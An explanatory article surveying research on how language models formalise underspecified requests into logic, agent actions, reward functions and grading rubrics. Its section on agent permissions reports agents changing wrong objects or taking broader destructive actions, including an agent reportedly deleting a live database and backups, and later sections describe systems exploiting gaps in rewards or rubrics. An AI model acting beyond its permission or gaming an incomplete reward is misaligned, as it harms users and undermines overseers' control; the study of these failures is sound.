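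It is better evidence that a formal-looking answer may not come from the formulas. The models were instructed to base their classification on running the solver, but often reported that a conclusion followed, or was contradicted, when the solver's answer was "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% with unusable code excluded.

Models also invented rules during translation. One clause required each party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and a clause about obligations that survive the contract. The prompt had asked for background assumptions, so some additions were expected, but these had no basis in the original clause. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral answer, then letting a lawyer decide whether to accept them.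 In the confidentiality example, that set would be the missing link.

### Translating back to check

Few people can compare a page of logic with the law it came from. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested an automatic check:

1. A model translates a rule into logic.
2. In a separate call, the model sees only the formula and describes it in English.
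3. In a third call, it sees only that description and translates it into logic again.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If there is none, they are equivalent.

They applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first the formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. Some disagreements occurred because the English description restated an exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. In other cases, a numerical limit depended on a condition that got lost.

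When the formulas disagreed, a model judged which step had gone wrong and redid the work from there. This raised agreement to between 78.9% and 85.7%. But with Claude, more than half of these judgments placed the error in the third step. Redoing that step changes only the second formula, so it can resolve a false alarm but doesn't change the original translation.

False alarms seem to be common. One of the researchers compared 25 formulas with the original rules without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed the check, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were also faithful. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a pass is more informative than a failure.

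Two formulas can still agree and share the same wrong assumption. Take the request to divide shifts "fairly" among Ana, Ben and Chloe. The first translation might be *a* = *b* = *c*. An accurate description of that formula is "everyone works the same number of shifts", which translates back into *a* = *b* = *c*. The solver confirms that the formulas are equivalent, even if the manager wanted a 6, 3, 3 split. The first step dropped the word "fairly", so the later steps work without it. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a condition dropped in the first step can go unnoticed in the same way. Translating the original text both times would help with accidental omissions, but a model with a strong default may well make the same choice twice.

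Another option is to compare the English description with the original sentence, as Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) do in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. One of their examples is the rule that an item added to a list at a "valid" position should end up there. If positions are counted from zero, position 3 in a three-item list is valid for adding an item at the end but not for reading one. The model that compared the descriptions gave a low score to a formula that excluded position 3, and the system rejected the formula.

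The comparison missed a different problem in another formula, which got a perfect score even though it crashed when the new item was null, a special value that stands for "nothing". The system found this by running the formulas on generated inputs, and then used the null case to ask a simulated user which formula was right, since a concrete case is easier to judge than a pair of formulas. With a fairly small model, the whole method raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another.

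### What an agent may do

In an optimization problem, any solution that satisfies the constraints is acceptable. People who give instructions usually assume something closer to the opposite, that whatever they haven't permitted is off limits. For example, a request to delete one old file is not permission to delete the files next to it, even though nothing in the request rules that out. An agent that can change real systems therefore has to work out which actions it has permission to take.

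Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how well agents do this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It has 69 families of tasks from the running of software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. The system and the correct action stayed the same within a family, while the wording varied along three axes:

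- **Action**, with four levels from a fully specified operation to a vague one.
- **Target**, with four levels from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Potential damage**, with two levels: a contained system, or a shared or live one where a mistake would affect others and be irreversible.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 in total. The researchers ran five combinations of agent and model, with requests for human confirmation switched off, and compared the system's state before and after each run.

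Depending on the combination, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, either by changing the wrong object or by doing something broader or more destructive than the task required. Across all runs, including those where it took no action, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The next table shows how the wording affected the runs in which an agent acted, from the clearest or safest level of each axis to the vaguest or most dangerous.

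| Axis | Did the right thing and nothing more | Changed a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Potential damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

The low success rate for vague targets is not surprising in itself. If several branches fit the description "the old one", most guesses will be wrong. What matters more is that the agents guessed at all: with the vaguest targets, they still acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs. (How often they asked a question instead varied widely with the model and the software around it.)

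Cues about potential damage had almost no effect. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing in both cases. This may partly explain the result, though a careful engineer would still have been more cautious after reading that the system was live.

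Agents did more than they should have in 16.0% of runs on tasks about release pipelines and 77.2% of runs on tasks about infrastructure and monitoring. In infrastructure and monitoring, a small change often involves changing a setting that many things share. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert may edit the rules that control all of them.

These were small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The test also switched off the confirmation step that most products let users require before an agent acts. But confirmation may be a weak safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. They also describe a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a task for a test environment reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups. In October 2026, ABC News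 reported OpenAI's account of agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

One remedy is to require support for each action, instead of only checking that nothing forbids it. A system by She et al. examines every action before the agent carries it out. It checks that the tool suits the task and that details such as an amount or a recipient can be traced to the request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. It also checks whether the request has another plausible interpretation. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent tries to send him $30, the tool check should stop it.

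The usual alternative is to have a model judge directly whether an action matches the user's intent. On one benchmark, that approach made the wrong decision in 44.3% of the runs where the agent had departed from the user's intent, compared with 2.1% for the new system. On a second benchmark, the figures were 32.4% and 18.7%, and the new system interrupted 13.0% of successful runs, compared with 31.2% for direct judgment. The check for other interpretations is probably the hardest to get right, because a model has to identify a second interpretation before it can stop the agent from acting on the first.

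## Reward functions and grading rubrics

Many requests are for more of one thing and less of another, which requires a reward function rather than a constraint that rules an action out. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many behaviours, often in a simulator, and learns to favour the ones that score well. Language models can now write the formula from a request of a sentence or two.

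Designing reward functions is hard even for specialists. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

### Deliver quickly and carefully

Suppose a user wants a delivery robot to "deliver quickly and carefully", and a language model has to turn this into a reward function. The model has to pick features that the robot can measure, choose how each one affects the score, and give each a weight. It might use the number of minutes, *T*, for "quickly" and the number of jolts to the parcel, *J*, for "carefully":

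*R* = −*T* − *wJ*

The weight *w* is the number of minutes it is worth spending to avoid one jolt. Route A takes 10 minutes with 3 jolts, and route B takes 16 minutes with none, so

*R*(A) = −10 − 3*w* and *R*(B) = −16.

The robot takes route A when *w* is below 2 and route B when it is above 2. The request doesn't indicate which range fits the user's needs. A courier of legal documents and a courier of wedding cakes could use the same words and need different routes. If the model sets *w* to 1, the robot takes route A, even though the formula penalizes jolts.

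The form of the penalty matters too. With *w* still at 1, squaring the number of jolts is enough to change the route:

| Penalty for jolts | Score of A | Score of B | Route taken | B wins when *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* for each jolt | −13 | −16 | A | 2 |
| *w* times the square of the number of jolts | −19 | −16 | B | 2/3 |
| *w* once, if there are any jolts | −11 | −16 | A | 6 |

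Now add route C, which crosses a garden. It takes 8 minutes with no jolts but crushes a flower bed. The original formula gives it −8, which beats both other routes for any *w* of zero or more. A formula that took account of the flowers would need another term,

*R* = −*T* − *wJ* − *vF*,

where *F* is the number of flower beds crushed. Leaving the term out has the same effect as setting *v* to zero. With *w* at 1, the robot avoids the garden only if *v* is above 5, and no change to *w* can make up for the missing term.

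A human courier told to deliver "carefully" would know to avoid damaging the customer's flowers, but the reward function gives zero weight to anything it doesn't list. Most of these omissions are harmless, since few customers care which side of the street the robot uses. But a system that searches thoroughly for a high score will tend to find shortcuts that cause harm the function doesn't count.

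### Early methods for writing rewards

One early approach was to have the model fill in a template. Ma and colleagues describe L2R, a 2023 system in which one language model completes a standard description of how a robot should move. A second model turns the description into code by setting the numbers in ready-made reward terms. A user can read the description and correct it before training starts. But the template's designers chose its features in advance, so the user can't add flower beds if the template has no place for them.

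In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3's yes-or-no answers as the reward instead of a formula. They gave the model a description of what an agent had just done and asked whether those actions met the user's objective.

Users could explain what they wanted by example. In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. One user might reject anything below 30% and another anything below 60%. A single example with a short explanation was enough for GPT-3 to give accurate rewards, but without the explanation its accuracy dropped by about 32% on average. Users can correct the examples but have no weights to inspect. If the examples don't cover something, the reward depends on the model's default.

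Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, searches for good reward code:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A simulated robot trains on each one that runs, and a fixed success score, *F*, rates the results.
3. GPT-4 receives the best function, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.
4. The search repeats this for five rounds and keeps the function with the highest *F*.

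In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. A revised version of the reward was

*R* = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin,

where closeness depends on the distance between the fingertips and the object. The rotation term rises exponentially as the object nears its target, and the spin penalty applies only above a speed of 0.5. GPT-4 chose the features, their forms and their weights. Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts 83% of the time.

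A programmer can read Eureka's code and see each term separately. Other users can judge only what the robot does.

A more basic limit is that the search can't reveal a preference that *F* omits. If *F* counts only minutes and jolts, the route through the garden gets the best score, and further rounds of search will favour rewards that lead the robot there. Two rewards that lead to equally fast and smooth deliveries get the same score on *F*, even if only one of them keeps the robot off the flowers.

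Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the success score may not match what people want. They also tested a version in which a person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and described in words what to change. The resulting robot ran slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, so it would have ranked lower on a success score based on speed alone. But a large majority of 20 people preferred it, and its gait was safer and more stable.

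Text2Reward, another early system, uses this kind of feedback as a normal step. It writes reward code from the user's request and the simulator's code, then revises the reward code in response to human feedback, according to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025). Someone who sees the robot crush a flower bed can object without reading any code. But this works only if someone sees the harm happen and recognises it as harm.

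When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, the resulting reward beat both the human one and those from Eureka's ordinary search on every task they tried. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a formula. If so, asking a user whether a list of variables leaves anything out could be more useful than asking whether 0.3 is the right weight for one of them.

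### Newer methods

LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, does not need a human-written success score. A language model uses descriptions of the system and the task to write both candidate reward functions and the measures for ranking them. LEARN-Opt performed about as well as Eureka or better, although the average candidate failed and finding a good one took several runs.

For an underspecified request, this adds another choice that the model makes without telling the user. A model that left flower beds out of the reward may well leave them out of its measures of success too. The user can correct the descriptions at the start, but the design has no later step where a person approves the measures.

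Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tries to identify which terms of a reward are uncertain. The method compares the code for each term with other reward code, both as text and by meaning, and computes

uncertainty = 1 − the higher of the two similarity scores.

A term with similarity scores of 0.4 and 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The system has a model rewrite the most uncertain terms, then tunes the weights by automatic search. The uncertainty score can identify unusual code, but it doesn't measure doubt about what the user meant. A standard penalty for jolts would get a low uncertainty score even if the user cared only about the hardest jolt, and a missing term would have no score.

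Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that people care about how a task gets done as well as whether it gets done. Their system keeps an existing reward for completing the task and adds two more based on the user's instructions. One depends on which subtask the agent chooses after the previous one, and the other on how it carries out each subtask. For a delivery robot, these could express "drop off the cakes first" and "drive slowly while carrying them".

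The designers use the success score only to evaluate the finished agent, so it can't make the rewards depart from the instructions. In experiments that included human participants, agents trained this way followed the instructions better than agents with a single added reward. The user can see and edit the instructions, but how unstated preferences are handled still depends on the model.

### Finding the weights by asking

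Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose getting the weights from the user's preferences. The designer first lists the user's objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". For the delivery robot, asking why the robot should be careful might lead to "nothing gets damaged", which covers the garden as well as the parcel.

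The designer then chooses a measurement for each objective and removes redundant ones. For example, if speed and road surface fully determine the number of jolts, a reward that includes both doesn't need a term for jolts.

To fit the weights, the system asks the user to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose *w* is between 0 and 8, and the user is offered a delivery that takes 10 minutes with one jolt or one that takes 14 minutes with none. If the user chooses the faster delivery, *w* is below 4. The system could then offer 10 minutes with one jolt or 12 minutes with none. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions the range is a quarter of a minute wide.

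With *n* features, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

*n* log(*nS*/ε),

where *S* is the size of the initial range and ε is the error the designer will accept. Each question splits the set of weights that still fit the earlier answers, so the answers can never contradict one another. But this also means that the method has no way of detecting a mistake. If a user answers carelessly, the true weights may drop out for good. The paper offers a method and proofs rather than experiments, so how well people would answer such questions remains open.

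### Who loses when one group gains

When a reward function is used to allocate help among people, a weight of zero can leave someone without any. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied this using data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers health information in weekly automated voice messages. Health workers can phone only some of the participants each week to encourage them to keep listening. The simulations covered 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week for 2,100 people.

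This kind of planning problem is called a restless bandit. People's engagement changes from week to week whether or not they get a call, and the planner has to decide whom to call next. The default reward is one point for each week a participant listens a lot. A health worker can change the priorities by giving a language model an instruction, which the model turns into a new reward function based on income, education and age.

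An earlier system based on Google's Gemini Pro was instructed to prioritize people with low incomes in allocating a limited number of calls. It wrote a reward function that increased the benefit to them, but the benefit to highly educated people fell. The instruction hadn't mentioned education, but education is correlated with income, so shifting calls toward people with low incomes can leave fewer for highly educated people.

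Naming two groups leaves another choice open. Verma and colleagues give two possible formulas for a request of this kind. Applied to "prioritize low-income and older people", they assign the following points for each week of high engagement:

| Person | Adding the two priorities | Multiplying them |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income and older | 2 | 1 |
| Only one of the two | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

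Both formulas are plausible readings of "and". They also give no points for anyone outside the two groups, although the request was to prioritize those groups, not to exclude everyone else.

Verma and colleagues separate writing the reward functions from choosing among them. A language model writes 20 candidates, and a separate program scores each one against every part of the request. The user decides how to combine the scores. For example, a candidate that scores 10 for one group and 2 for the other beats a candidate that scores 5 for both if the rule is to maximize the sum, but loses if the rule is to maximize the lower score.

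The user can also ask the program to keep the distribution of benefits the same for every feature the request didn't mention. Putting this condition into the language model's prompt did little good, but scoring it separately worked:

| Method | Gain for the named groups (summed %) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Earlier system, condition in the prompt | −0.3 | 0.276 |
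| Separate scoring | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Separate scoring, condition included | 15.4 | 0.099 |

The unintended shift measures how far the distribution of benefits moved across the unmentioned features. Part of its fall to 0.099 is automatic, because the program used the same measure to choose among candidates. The gain for the named groups is stronger evidence, because the researchers used a different measure for the final evaluation. All the results come from simulations in which the effects of the phone calls were partly invented. The method also protects only features in the data, so a shift away from people who live far from a clinic would go unnoticed if nobody had recorded distance.

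### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than take it literally. They compare this to the pragmatic reading of language, with the designer as the speaker.

Let θ be a possible set of true weights, θ̃ the weights the designer wrote, and *M* the environment they were written for. Then

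*P*(θ | θ̃, *M*) ∝ *P*(θ) × exp(β θ·φ(θ̃)) / *Z*(θ).

φ(θ̃) lists the average amount of each feature, such as minutes and jolts, that the robot would produce in *M* by following the written reward. Multiplying each amount by its true weight and adding the results gives θ·φ(θ̃), the true value of that behaviour. The parameter β measures how well the designer chooses rewards, and *P*(θ) is the probability of the true weights before seeing the written ones. *Z*(θ) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a reward is strong evidence only if it does better than the alternatives.

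Suppose the designer of the delivery robot considered only routes A and B, and had two formulas to choose from, one with *w* = 1, which leads to A, and another that leads to B. The designer wrote the first. Let β be 1. If avoiding a jolt is really worth 1 minute, the true scores are −13 for A and −16 for B, and the designer would write the formula for A with a probability of 0.95. If it is really worth 3 minutes, A's true score is −19 and the probability falls to 0.05. The written formula is therefore good evidence that the true value is below 2 minutes, but it hardly distinguishes 0.5 from 1.5.

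The designer's reward function provides no evidence about flower beds. Neither A nor B crosses one, so the true value of *v* doesn't affect the calculation, and each possible value stays as probable as it was before. The designer may have left the value at zero only because they never considered flower beds.

The robot still has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 8. Route C then scores either −8 or −16, an average of −12, which beats A's −13. A robot that maximizes the average would still take route C and crush the flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. Route C's worst score, −16, is lower than A's −13, so the robot takes route A.

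"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. The robot often drove into the lava when it followed the written reward literally, but mostly avoided it when it used inverse reward design, even without a lava detector. The method worked less well when the robot first sorted everything it saw into the familiar terrain types. The written reward was then no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to infer what else the designer might have meant.

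The approach depends on several assumptions:

- The robot knows which environment the designer had in mind.
- The written reward works fairly well there, and the designer's mistakes are random rather than systematic.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot can represent.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The tests used simple grid maps and simulated designers, so they are weak evidence about how real people write rewards.

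The assumption about the designer is especially doubtful when a language model writes the reward. A model that produces a formula in one attempt hasn't tested it in any environment. Eureka does test its formulas, but against the success score *F*, so they are evidence about *F* and only indirectly about what the user wants. A language model's omissions are also likely to be systematic, since it tends to repeat its defaults.

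### Rubrics as reward functions

The quality of an essay or a piece of medical advice is harder to measure than minutes and jolts. For such tasks, developers often use a rubric, and a judge, usually another language model, checks an answer against each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the results into a score between 0 and 1:

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *wₖcₖ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₖ*)

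Each *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the weight of that criterion. This is a reward function whose features are yes-or-no questions, and, again, anything the rubric omits has a weight of zero.

In their experiments, a language model wrote the criteria and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. This score depends on both the model's labels and the researchers' weights, and the person who asked the question has seen neither.

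Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked best. But a user who reads the criteria can't tell how much weight the judge gave each one.

Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics to train a small model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The trained model scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics could see a good reference answer, and 32.0% when it could not. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and training with a one-to-ten rating, without a rubric or reference answer, gave 23.9%. Model-written rubrics are useful even when they are incomplete, and a reference answer can supply some of what the question leaves out.

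### Criteria that models miss

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. For the human rubrics, two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their criteria. Many criteria covered things the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

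Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models missed between 46% and 74% of the critical criteria. The paper's text describes this as nearly half, which fits only the better results. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria the models wrote matched nothing in the human rubric, and Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations.

The label "hallucination" is too harsh for some of the criteria that models add. A criterion gets that label if it doesn't match any human criterion, and the matching rule is strict. The two must check the same thing, and the model's version can't be much broader or vaguer, so they should accept and reject essentially the same answers. If the human rubric for the walking tour didn't mention toilets, a model that required them would have added a hallucination, even if the requirement was sensible.

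Rubric length also affects the scores. Most human rubrics had four to six criteria, while three of the five methods averaged more than 13. If a model writes 15 distinct criteria and the human rubric has five, ten of the model's will usually count as wrong even if the other five match perfectly. The automatic matcher also agreed with a human on only 79% of a sample of 200.

The stronger evidence is how well judges chose the better answer with each kind of rubric:

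| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The same judges did far better with human rubrics, so the problem was mainly in writing the rubrics rather than applying them. On 100 of the pairs, human judges were also right more often with human rubrics (92%) than with rubrics from Gemini (61%). The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap in ordinary use is probably smaller.

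Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with about 58% with a full rubric it wrote itself. A user may therefore improve a model's rubric more by adding a couple of criteria than by having the model write a longer one.

One of the benchmark's instructions, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%. The human rubric required an answer to point out the missing rate, ask for it, and not calculate with a guessed one. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate.

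A system trained on the model's rubric would learn to guess. The human rubric also makes a debatable choice, since some users would prefer an answer that shows the result at several rates. The rubric determines whether training rewards a system for making choices without telling the user.

The instruction is also a poor guide to the criteria in safety cases. One request was for a graphic, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human-written rubric required a refusal, but the model-written rubric's criterion was whether the answer included the requested details. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in fewer than 30% of the safety cases with model-written rubrics, compared with about 90% with human-written ones.

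### Exploiting an incomplete rubric

A gap in a rubric gets worse when a model is trained on that rubric, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks. In another example, the criterion is too loose. An answer got full marks for a wrong definition of convergence because the rubric didn't specify what a correct definition should contain.

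Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the researchers trained three small models, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

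Writing out the bad answers mattered more to the improvement than rubric length. When the attacking model only described possible flaws, average accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with the original rubrics. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

The same procedure could help with reward functions. A model asked to invent a terrible delivery with a high score might well suggest driving through the garden. But RubricArmor can repair only the flaws that its judge can detect. Most models can detect a factual error such as placing Paris in Asia, but only the user knows whether avoiding a jolt is worth one minute or three.

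## Detecting that a choice was open

Users can't settle an open choice that nobody has noticed. The usual way to find open choices automatically is to have a model write several programs for the same request, run them on the same inputs and group those that behave alike. If there is more than one group, the request probably left something open. For example, given a request to sort a list, some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order.

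### Grouping programs by what they do

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a system that uses these groups to decide when to question the user:

1. A model writes test inputs for the request. The system makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs, with its randomness set high enough for them to differ.
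3. The system runs every program on every input and groups programs that give identical outputs.
4. If there is only one group, the system returns a program from it. Otherwise the model compares one program from each group and writes questions about whatever in the request caused the difference.
5. The system adds the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the system flagged 140 of 427 tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten participants answered them, and the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants could see the tests that would grade the code, so the gain reflects accurate answers that real users may not give.

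Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, describe SpecFix, which rewrites the request instead of asking about it. SpecFix samples 20 programs and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of programs in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all 20 behave alike, 0.33 if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 if they split evenly. SpecFix then looks for the largest group that satisfies every example in the request, and has a model make the smallest edit that would lead to that behaviour.

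One request was to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels. In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants. The example in the request matched the other 10%, so choosing the majority interpretation would have been wrong.

Examples can also expose a mistake that all the programs share. Another request was to delete "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 programs kept one copy of each repeated connection, but the example showed that every copy should be deleted. ClarifyGPT's rule would have treated this request as clear because there was only one group. SpecFix caught the problem because all 20 programs failed the example. In tests of GPT-4o on the HumanEval benchmark, reducing the entropy alone, which is the only option when a request has no examples, raised the pass rate by 0.9% in relative terms. Matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and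 doing both raised it by 6.8%.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis measured how often samples agree on a wrong interpretation. In a typical case, the task is to find the maximum of a mixed list. Given 3, 7.5 and "a", all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs return 7.5, but the tests require the largest whole number, 3. The programs form a single group, so the method detects no open choice.

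Semantic collapse occurs when programs repeatedly sampled from a model all behave alike even though the task description allows several behaviours. A collapse is "detrimental" if the shared behaviour also fails the benchmark's tests. The detection algorithm samples one program at a time and runs it on the benchmark's test inputs. It stops as soon as a program behaves differently from the first, and if ten in a row agree, the task counts as collapsed.

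The study covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. It also used versions of each benchmark with underspecified descriptions. In the MBPP versions, which came from *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), every description was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

| Benchmark | Detrimental collapse, original descriptions | Effect of underspecified descriptions |
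|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | About 3% of tasks | 1.07 to 3.67 times as much |
| MBPP | 10% to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times as much, reaching 23% to 55% of tasks |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as much |

A model can make the same mistake ten times on a clear problem, especially a hard one from a programming competition, so the figures for the original descriptions don't measure how often an open choice was hidden. The increase on MBPP is better evidence, because only the descriptions changed. The upper end of that increase partly reflects the contradictory descriptions, which no program can fully satisfy. With GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse affected 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, 32.3% of the incomplete ones and 49.7% of the contradictory ones.

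Underspecification added almost nothing on LiveCodeBench. Richter and Papadakis point out that its descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for missing text. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar result the same way. One problem in that paper asks for the smallest possible sum of five distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to 4. Without the words "distinct positive", five 1s would be allowed, giving a sum of 5, but the description also gives the answer as 18, which rules that out.

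Examples are probably only part of the explanation. Nearly all HumanEval tasks include them too. Yet when Akli and colleagues removed one requirement from each description, the ten models they tested lost 7.9 to 15.3 percentage points on HumanEval, while nine of the ten changed by no more than 2 points on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench descriptions also state numerical limits and input formats in detail, and models fail many of the problems however they are worded.

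Richter and Papadakis found that disagreement between sampled programs was 2.79 times as high on average when descriptions were underspecified. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look for an open choice, though agreement is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### How many samples would be enough

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of writing a program that behaves differently from its usual one. The probability that *k* samples all behave in the usual way is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If *p* were greater than some limit ε, this would be less than (1 − ε)*ᵏ*. To keep the risk of being misled below δ, we need

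(1 − ε)*ᵏ* ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of samples needed:

*k* = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

If n samples all agree, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the next one has at most a probability ε = 1 − δ^(1/n) of behaving differently. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ten identical samples give an ε of about 0.26.

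| Identical samples | Highest remaining chance that the next one differs | Cost of sampling for 378 MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | 1% | About $391 |

(The costs are Richter and Papadakis's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The formula gives 299 for the last row.)

An interpretation that the model chooses 10% of the time, like the correct one in the vowel example, has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples and a 12% chance in twenty. More randomness helps without requiring more samples. Raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 cut detrimental collapse on MBPP from 15.1% to 10.3%.

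The bound covers only differences that the test inputs reveal. The two programs for the mixed list agree whenever the largest number is whole, so a test set containing only such lists would put them in the same group. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmarks' inputs with model-generated ones, detrimental collapse rose slightly on most of the underspecified sets but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

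A larger problem is that the bound describes what the model tends to write, while the open choice depends on what the user wants. Suppose two people type the same request for the maximum of a mixed list, and one wants 7.5 while the other wants 3. The model's programs will follow the same pattern for both. If they always return the largest number of any kind, even a million samples won't reveal that the second person wanted something else. Agreement among the samples can't show whether everyone interprets the request this way or only the model does.

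### Asking about the wrong difference

A method based on disagreement can also find a real difference and miss the important one. Suppose the user wants 3 for the mixed list, but all ten programs return 7.5. The programs differ only on an empty list, where some raise an error and others return nothing. The model asks about the empty list, and the user answers. The next ten programs all agree, but they still return 7.5 for the mixed list.

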